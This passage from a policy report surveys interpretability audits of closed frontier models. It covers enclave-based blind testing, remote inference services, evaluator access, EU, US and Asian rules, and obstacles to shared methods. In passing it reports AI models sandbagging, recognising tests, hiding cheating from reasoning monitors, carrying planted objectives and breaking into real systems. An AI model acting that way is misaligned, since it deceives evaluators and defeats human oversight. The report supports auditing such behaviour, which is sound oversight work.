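1. One side rents the enclave and starts it with software that both sides trust.
2. The chip signs a report with a cryptographic hash of that software, and each side checks the hash against the version it expects.
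3. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both encrypted.
4. Each side approves the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code if the software confirms that those parts use only permitted operations, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Google DeepMind announced the first such tests of a closed model in August 2026. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an auditing research institute, each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this secrecy to keeping exam questions from a student until the exam.

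These tests covered only the model's behaviour, not its activations. But the design should also suit a linear probe well. A probe consists of multiplications, additions and one simple function, so the software could easily confirm that its code sends nothing out. The evaluator could keep the probe's coefficients secret, and the enclave would release only a score.

The pilot required more trust in Google than the ideal version would. Normally, a cloud provider and a chipmaker would have to collude to defeat the enclave. Here, Google supplied both the cloud and the model, and its own services signed and verified the report on the software. AVERI accepted the setup even though it could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary. An enclave can also fail technically. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper on an earlier prototype, warns that one broken enclave could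 leak the sensitive data.

The technology has advanced quickly. A 2024 trial by the non-profit OpenMined, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's institute, used GPT-2, which was already public, and five rows of test data. The 2025 prototype ran a compressed Llama 3 model slowly on ordinary processors. The Gemini pilot used one Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each.

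Larger models already run in enclaves. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that enclave protection slowed a model with 229 billion parameters by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, and they also ran one with 397 billion. Both work for Confidential.ai, apparently a vendor of this technology, and they measured speed rather than security. Their eight GPUs have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it would have to be compressed or spread over several machines. Trask and colleagues name protected clusters of many machines as their next goal.

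Interpretability experiments may run more slowly than these figures suggest. Asad and Grunseid found slowdowns of 30–40% with badly configured software, partly because each instruction to the GPU takes longer inside an enclave. They avoided most of the slowdown by bundling the instructions. An experiment that interrupts the model to read or replace activations might lose some of that benefit.

Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, which a standard could reduce by supplying approved code and contract terms. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

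### A remote research service

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps models loaded on shared hardware so that researchers do not have to host them. A researcher writes an experiment with a free software library called NNsight, which converts the experiment into a list of operations that it sends to the server. The server inserts those operations into the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher marked to save. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three neurons to a high value makes a small Llama model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

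The server can also do the final calculation itself. In a patching experiment, it can return the logit difference without sending the activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did this for speed, but it also reduces how much information could leak.

NDIF hosts no closed models, and its largest model is Llama 3.1 405B. A developer that used the service would have to give its weights to the host. Because the code is public, the developer could instead install the software on its own servers and use it as an interface for approved experiments, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider technically feasible. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the shared service is free for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart.

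Auditors doing interpretability work on the largest closed models today can realistically either work on-site or use an interface run by the developer. Enclaves protect the auditor's prompts as well as the weights, so they look like the better long-term option if they can handle models that large.

### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Publicly described access has mostly been behavioural:

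| Evaluator | Year | What it examined | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less before release |
| METR | 2025 | An OpenAI model | Written reasoning, and a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own |
| UK and US government institutes | 2025 | Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | Several versions of the safety filters, with details of known weaknesses |
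| AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute | 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Secret prompts run in an enclave |
| METR | 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Queries and visible reasoning for ten business days, plus information from Anthropic |

METR's ten days in September 2026 were half the minimum for AL1.

Sources disagree about whether any outsider has had deeper access. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not piloted white-box access to a closed model. In November, Trask and colleagues wrote that "many evaluators" receive weights for some high-stakes work, including activation probing. They name no examples, and say access to frontier weights tends to go to evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Both statements could be true if such evaluators do not count as external. The UK institute has grey-box access to some models, but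 rarely publishes internal tests that others could repeat.

Regulators have little public evidence about how well outsiders can inspect a closed model. Even a short public description of each audit would help, if it listed the layers the auditors could read, the operations they could run and the time they had.

### From open-weight models to closed ones

Auditors can develop a method on an open-weight model and then apply it to a closed one. The general procedure should carry over fairly well, because most language models have a similar structure. In Trask and colleagues' enclave setup, each side can supply a mock version of its model or test so that the other can write compatible code. An open-weight model could serve as the mock model.

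The trained parts of a method do not transfer easily between models. A probe with 8,192 coefficients cannot run on a layer with 12,000 activations, and even in two layers of the same size, the same position may represent unrelated things. The auditor therefore has to train a new probe on the closed model, which requires enough access to run thousands of labelled prompts for training as well as the prompts for the final test.

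It is harder to know whether a method's error rates carry over. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The survey dates from 2024, and researchers have since tested larger models. It shows that researchers had mostly tested methods on weaker models, but not that the methods fail on stronger ones.

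The evidence from closed models is mixed. Google's probes for cyberattack requests work well on Gemini, but Google knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples. Unknown objectives are harder to find. Even with Anthropic's best internal tool, AI agents without access to the training data seldom found the objective planted in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A developer could measure the error rates directly by planting known behaviours in copies of its closed model. Outside auditors would examine those copies and some unaltered ones with the same access they would have in a real audit, without knowing which had been altered. The developer would need to use several training methods to plant each behaviour, because the method affected how well the tools worked in the LASR Labs experiments.

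## What do existing laws and standards ask for?

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires developers to use interpretability methods. The European Union comes closest. Its code of practice for the most advanced models lists activations among the things evaluators may need to see, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had detailed rules for demanding a model's weights. US state laws mostly require developers to publish safety documents and report incidents.

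### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) explains. For example, software that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system, but the model inside it might be Gemini, a general-purpose model that many other products use. The Act's rules about interpreting AI apply to the hiring software, while Gemini has separate rules.

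*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

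Both articles are about outputs. Suppose the hiring software scores an applicant 42 out of 100. If the screen shows that a missing qualification lowered the score, and the manual states how often such scores are wrong, a recruiter could probably interpret the result well enough without anyone examining the model's activations. Recital 72 goes further and calls for designs that let deployers understand how the system works, but recitals explain the purpose of a law and do not create duties.

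Nobody has to comply with either article yet, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to the copy of *Article 13* published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

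Frontier models come under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 does not mention interpretability, but it does not limit evaluations to output tests, so an agreed method for testing a model's internals could count as a standardised protocol.

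Article 53 also requires developers of most general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. The standard form includes the model's architecture, size, training data and energy use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A regulator who read a completed form would know how the developer built the model, but not what the model had learned to compute.

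These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### What the Code of Practice gives evaluators

Article 55 lets developers show compliance by following a code of practice. The Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Developers that have not signed must find another way to show the Commission that they meet their duties.

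The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, applies only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter never uses the word "interpretability". Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and model organisms, but not probes or activation patching.

Appendix 3.4 still creates a substantial opportunity for interpretability. It requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients, logits and written reasoning. Teams should also get the version with the fewest safety measures, enough computing power to repeat their tests, and help from engineers. The appendix gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 extends these provisions to independent external evaluators.

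An evaluator with that access could train a linear probe on a closed model. It is less certain that they could also use patching or steering, because Appendix 3.4 does not mention overwriting activations. They would have to argue that this came under "other technical details", the last item on the list.

The words "as appropriate" give the developer considerable discretion. The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and developers must also consider whether deeper access would endanger the model's security. A developer could argue that a test of knowledge about biological weapons needs only outputs, and would often be right. The same argument would be weaker for a test for sandbagging, because a model that hides an ability produces misleading outputs.

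Developers also don't need external evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can run interpretability audits, so this exception could matter in practice.

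External evaluators get shallower access to a model after its release. Under Measure 3.5, they get free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures, but the measure does not list activations. The measure also bars the developer from training on evaluators' prompts without permission and normally from delaying publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

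### Passages that come close to interpretability

The chapter's glossary mentions "transparency-increasing techniques" as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. Its example is a legible record of the model's reasoning that represents the model's "inner workings". Written reasoning is an output, so a developer could satisfy this passage without any internal evidence. It is harder to show that the reasoning represents the inner workings, as Anthropic found when it investigated the 2026 security incidents.

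Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. These include retraining the model and changing its prompts or tools. Suppressing a model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would fit this purpose well, but signatories do not have to use that technique.

Appendix 1.3.3 lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a potential source of systemic risk, which signatories must take into account when they identify risks. This duty is weak because every frontier model is hard to explain, and a developer could acknowledge that in a sentence without doing anything about it.

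The chapter's definition of "state of the art" may matter more than any of these passages. The chapter requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. If researchers showed that a test of a model's internals caught sandbagging much more reliably than tests of its outputs, signatories would have trouble justifying leaving it out, even if nobody amended the Code. The evidence from audits so far is too mixed to have that effect.

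Signatories must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, what access they gave internal and external evaluators. The report must include the results of relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office should therefore know which evaluators have seen activations. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed.

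### What the Commission can demand

The Code relies on developers to arrange evaluations. *Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts for this, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August 2026. The access it allows the Commission to request may include:

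- the model's weights;
- the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- permission to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model";
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The third item seems to cover both reading and overwriting activations, although the regulation does not name any interpretability method. If so, the Commission could run any method that needs only the finished model, including patching and steering, but it might not be able to run a before-and-after comparison.

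The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the Commission's access where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, because the logs could reveal the test prompts.

This is a power to investigate particular models, and the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The regulation does not specify which tests the Commission should run or what result would count against a developer. Experts may be in short supply. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. People who know how to examine a frontier model's internals have often worked with a developer recently, because developers have the models. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the developer under evaluation can object to the appointment.

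*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Questioning a company is a much smaller step than demanding its model weights.

### The state of the harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request to support a law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

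The first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as primarily for organisations that provide high-risk systems. A quality management system is a set of procedures for running an organisation, such as who approves a change and who keeps the records, so a company could have an excellent one and still not know how its model works.

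The standards most relevant to Articles 13 and 14 are less advanced. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight, was still at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft.

No harmonised standard covers Article 55. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* concerns Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, which all deal with high-risk systems. For frontier models, the Code therefore serves in place of a harmonised standard. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in the drafting of EU AI standards in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

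### The United States

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside evaluators and incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. The law does not prescribe interpretability methods or entitle outside evaluators to any particular access.

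SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Evidence from the model's internals might help a developer tell deception from a mistake, but the developer can file its report without it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Like SB 53, the act relies on documents and incident reports.

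The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An audit of whether a company follows its own procedures could consist mostly of interviews and reviews of records, so the requirement does not guarantee that anyone will examine a model's internal workings.

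A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare argues that the government's use of export controls and release requests has created a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether government testers examine activations or only outputs.

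By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The news site Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. That would make internal testing easier to arrange, since the evaluators would already be where the weights are.

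The clearest American reference to interpretability is in a policy document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). It describes the inner workings of frontier systems as poorly understood, and treats this as an obstacle to using them in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan could help produce methods good enough to standardise, but it imposes no duty on developers.

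### China, South Korea, Singapore and ISO/IEC

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. When regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain its training data and the mechanism of its algorithm, and give technical help. A provider could presumably explain the mechanism by describing the model's design and training, without using mechanistic interpretability. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a voluntary document first published in 2024, lists poor explainability as a risk and recommends making AI more explainable. More rules are likely, since ifeng reported in November 2026 that the economic planning agency intends to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

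South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, divides its duties much as the EU does. The duty to explain results depends on how people use a system, not on the size of the model. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for uses such as healthcare and hiring, must have a plan for explaining the system's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as this is technically possible. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents.

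Singapore relies mainly on voluntary tools. AI Verify includes explainability among its principles, and its toolkit can estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. This method suits a model that decides loan applications from a few dozen figures better than it suits a frontier model.

The ISO/IEC specification on explainability, TS 6254, is also voluntary. An auditor could use its vocabulary in a report, but the specification includes no test with a pass mark.

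### Where a standard could be attached without new legislation

Appendix 3.4 of the Code is probably the best place to start, because it already covers activations and most of the leading Western developers have signed up to it. The AI Office could issue guidance on when access to activations is "appropriate". It could say, for example, that evaluators testing for sandbagging should be able to read activations from several layers and compare them with those of a version of the model told to sandbag. Guidance would not bind developers as a law does, but a signatory that ignored it would have to explain why. The Code's drafters recommended ongoing guidance of this sort and regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years.

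The Commission could also request a harmonised standard for Article 55. This would carry more weight, because compliance would bring a presumption of conformity, but it would be slow. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard two years after the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, and that standard covered a much more settled subject. An international standard might be quicker, since the Code's recitals recognise that signatories may be able to rely on one where it covers the same matters.

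Article 92 offers a third route, because the Commission must specify the technical means, tools and conditions in each decision requesting access. A software interface standard could supply the wording, so that the Commission would not have to negotiate from scratch over which layers its experts can read and which operations they can run. If a few decisions used the same wording, voluntary audits might come to use it too.

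In California, a published interpretability standard would give developers something specific to address when they describe how they incorporate standards. They could still say that they do not use it, but they would be saying so publicly. In Illinois, auditors could use the standard as one of their criteria if it fit the audit's scope. CAISI could write voluntary guidelines for federal testing, as ARI has proposed for reporting.

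### The instruments compared

This table leaves out bills that have not become law. "Access" means access to the model itself for someone outside the developer.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who checks | Access | Mention of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems | The provider, national authorities and sometimes an outside body | None specified | Interpreting outputs, with "interpretation tools" as an example |
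| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding, and enforceable since August 2026 | The AI Office | None specified | None |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, as a way to comply with Article 55 | The developer, external evaluators and the AI Office | Activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate" | Not by name, but it lists poor explainability as a source of risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 92, with its 2026 regulation | Binding once the Commission requests access | The AI Office or its appointed experts | Up to full weights and permission to modify the system's state | Not by name |
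| EN 18286 | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | Depends on the type of high-risk system | None, since it covers management procedures | Not its subject |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | State authorities | None required | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | State authorities | Main duties concern documents and incidents | Not among its main duties |
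| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors | Depends on the scope of the audit | Not among its main duties |
| US federal testing framework | Voluntary | The federal government | Up to 30 days before release, at an undisclosed depth | Undisclosed |
| US AI Action Plan | Policy, with no duties on developers | Nobody | None | Yes, as a research priority |
| China's 2023 interim measures | Binding for public services | Government regulators | Explanations and technical help during inspections | The "mechanism" of the algorithm |
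| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding since January 2026 | The science ministry | None specified for outside evaluators | Explaining results, for high-impact uses |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Voluntary | The company or a tester it chooses | Whatever the company allows | Explainability tests, mainly for simpler models |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary | Nobody by default | None | Yes, as terms and a classification of methods |

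## What keeps developers from adopting common methods?

Developers could agree on common interpretability methods without waiting for a law, but so far the leading companies have run separate research programmes with different ideas of what interpretability is for.

### What each developer is working towards

Anthropic has the most ambitious aim. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal as something like a medical scan, which would probably catch a wide range of faults in a model, from lying to seeking power. Anthropic planned to reach this goal by listing a model's features and tracing the circuits that connect them. It had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

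Amodei set a target for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In September 2026, when Anthropic investigated how its models had broken into real systems, it still trusted the models' written reasoning more than its interpretability results. Interpretability therefore seems some way from meeting that target.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed picking a safety problem, finding a task on today's models that stands in for it, and judging each tool by whether it helps with that task. They try simple methods first, including ones that use only prompts. They cite Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% when researchers steered it away from recognising tests. This showed that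 the first score was too low, even without a full account of how the model recognised tests. However, a stand-in task could stop resembling the real problem without anyone noticing. This may have happened with tools that find planted secrets but can't explain accidental behaviour.

OpenAI has tried building models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), its researchers trained small models in which nearly every weight is zero, so each part connects to only a few others. They could trace the circuit one model used to choose the right closing quotation mark in Python code. But these models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so developers can't build a frontier model this way for now.

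OpenAI also relies on reading what its models write while they reason. In 2025 its researchers found that if training penalized a model for writing about cheating, the model could learn to cheat without writing about it. They advised developers not to train directly on the reasoning. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then jointly argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) for keeping reasoning readable. That may be the closest the three companies' researchers have come to a common position, but it concerns the text a model produces, not the model's internals.

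Developers of open-weight models have contributed to interpretability research mainly by releasing the models. Researchers built *AuditBench* on Meta's Llama, and the US start-up Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai released 256 autoencoders for a Llama model in 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, are better known for their models than for interpretability research. These companies can't stop outsiders from testing a model once its weights are public, so a method could become normal practice on their models without their agreement.

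A standard based on Anthropic's original programme would measure how much of a model's computation an explanation covers. One based on Google DeepMind's would test whether a tool beats a simpler method on a useful task, and one based on readable reasoning might not require activations. Google DeepMind's test is probably the easiest to standardise, because a company can run it without accepting a particular theory of how models work.

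### Tools that fit only one model

Companies can share a method for training a probe or an autoencoder, but each has to train its own. The method may also need to change if their models have different architectures.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's R1, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. Most of its layers contain 256 small MLPs, called experts, and send each token to eight of them, along with one more expert that handles every token. This complicates activation patching. Suppose an auditor wants to copy one expert's activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt. If the model sent the second prompt to different experts, that expert has no activations to overwrite. The auditor could force the model to use the missing expert, or patch the layer's combined output. Two auditors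 who chose differently could get different scores for the same model.

Models also differ in how they implement attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next replaces ordinary attention in three quarters of its layers with a mechanism that needs less compute and keeps a running summary of the earlier text. Circuit tracing holds attention patterns fixed, so researchers would have to decide what to hold fixed in those layers instead. A standard could specify what a test must establish and let each developer justify the details, but that would make results harder to compare.

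### What testing costs

A rough calculation shows which methods a developer could afford to repeat for every model. Take a layer with 12,000 activations per token and an autoencoder with 16 million features, the size OpenAI used for GPT-4. The encoder and decoder together have about 384 billion weights. Training takes at most about six operations per weight per token, so 40 billion tokens would require:

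6 × 384 billion × 40 billion ≈ 9 × 10²² operations

One layer would take about 0.1% of 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in California's SB 53. A frontier developer can spare that much compute, but 100 layers would take about 9%, and efficient software would reduce that only by some constant factor. A linear probe takes almost no compute by comparison.

Staff time and delay may be bigger obstacles than computing power. Staff have to label the features, read the graphs and investigate false alarms while the company waits to release the model. If only one company does this, its rivals can release first. A common requirement would remove that disadvantage, but each company has a reason to prefer requirements that suit the tools it already has.

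### Trade secrets and legal exposure

Sharing an interpretability finding can reveal secrets even if the developer shares no weights or activations. Anthropic traced Claude Opus 4.6's stray answers in Russian to badly translated training examples, and a full public report on a fault like that would give competitors information about the company's training data. Written reasoning is also commercially valuable. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning from users.

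Anthropic has reasons both to share its methods and to keep them private. In 2025, Amodei wrote that the company would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. He presented this partly as a nudge to competitors to invest in the field. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei was stressing that rivals can adopt safety methods once a company publishes them, and that job candidates push other companies to match good practices. A company can publish a method and still keep the tools it trained on its own model. For example, the circuit-tracing code Anthropic released runs on open models, not on Claude.

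Lawsuits give developers another reason to be cautious about adopting common methods. Suppose a company's probe flags signs of deception in a model, the company releases it anyway, and the model later causes a loss. The victim's lawyers could use the test report to argue that the company knew about the danger. A company that never ran the test would have no such report. Complying with a safety law might not protect the company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that it should not, and agrees.

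But avoiding tests also carries legal risk, and a common standard would increase it. In the *T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather broadcast would have warned them about. The court held the owners responsible for not having reliable radios, even though most tugs didn't carry them. A court could reason the same way about a cheap, proven test for a dangerous fault. This argument is weak while interpretability tests remain unreliable, but it would become much stronger if developers endorsed a test in a published standard. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to oppose endorsing one.

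### The antitrust suit

Competition law limits what rival companies may agree on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, but acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day.

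Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they argue the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, so customers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

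The suit concerns the pace of development, and none of the reported claims challenges shared testing methods. The plaintiffs would also have to prove an agreement. Several executives publicly praised the same essay, which is some evidence of an agreement, but each might have supported a slowdown independently.

US courts usually weigh the benefits of standard-setting against its harm to competition. An agreement on how to calculate a probe's error rate should be fairly safe under that approach, because each company decides for itself what to release and when. An agreement not to release any model whose probe scores below 0.95 is closer to what the plaintiffs complain about, since it could keep products off the market. Companies could reduce the legal risk by agreeing only on the measurement and leaving the pass mark to a regulator.

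Developers that agree on common methods through a standards body still face antitrust risk. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal to approve it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law. A 2004 statute gives some protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them.

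The industry disagrees about how much of a problem this is. According to Fortune, Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw no need to wait for an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*, a set of answers the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for work on interpretability methods. For now, the suit is more likely to make company lawyers cautious about joint meetings than to make shared testing illegal.

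### What developers and researchers already share

Researchers who work on open models share many tools. They can read activations with NNsight or TransformerLens, two free software libraries, browse labelled features on Neuronpedia, and trace circuits with code from Anthropic or EleutherAI. Google DeepMind released large sets of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models in 2024 and again in December 2025, the month its interpretability team announced its turn to practical tasks.

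Some of these tools are becoming standards through use, in that a new researcher will probably pick one instead of writing another. But they are not yet as compatible as a standard would require. TransformerLens gives activations its own names, so the output of a model's sixth layer is "blocks.5.hook_resid_post" (layers are numbered from zero), while NNsight normally keeps the names the model's developer chose. The original TransformerLens loader also changes some weights by default, which leaves the model's predictions the same but alters some of its intermediate activations. A probe trained with one library could therefore give wrong scores with the other, even on the same model and layer. An auditor's report would have to state the library, its version and its settings.

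The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to connect AI models to other software and data, did become an industry standard. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025), part of the Linux Foundation, took it over in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic extended it together in January 2026, which the Agentic AI Foundation credits to its own neutral governance. But OpenAI had already adopted the protocol in March 2025, while Anthropic still controlled it. Commercial benefit probably mattered more at first, since a model that connects to more software is worth more to customers. Interpretability tools offer a company less, and if they help an auditor find a fault, the developer has to pay to fix it. Widespread use among researchers is therefore unlikely to lead to use on closed models unless buyers, insurers or regulators ask for it.

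### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation is the closest the industry has to a body that could write an interpretability standard. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in June to turn existing standards and regulations into criteria that assessors can check. Its 13 initial members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the chip designer Arm, the insurer Armilla AI, and two firms that help assess AI systems, Nemko and Naaia. The other six mainly use AI in their own industries: Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric, Mastercard and Ericsson. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developers are not among the initial members.

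The specifications have two layers, one for what an organisation must do and another for how an assessor evaluates it. In its FAQ, the Appia Foundation promises that the specifications will be free and explains that meeting them is a technical result, not proof of legal compliance. On launch day, Nemko Digital (2026), the AI arm of a product-testing company, gave a timetable with a full white paper and detailed specifications due in August. The foundation describes the specifications as still being drafted.

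Neither the Linux Foundation's announcement nor Appia's answers mention interpretability, but Appia's remit could include it because it covers criteria for assessing AI models. However, Appia builds on foundational standards from bodies such as ISO/IEC, and those bodies have not produced a test of a model's internals. Appia could fairly easily turn the vocabulary in TS 6254 into a reporting requirement, but it would have to base a test for hidden objectives on research that is still disputed.

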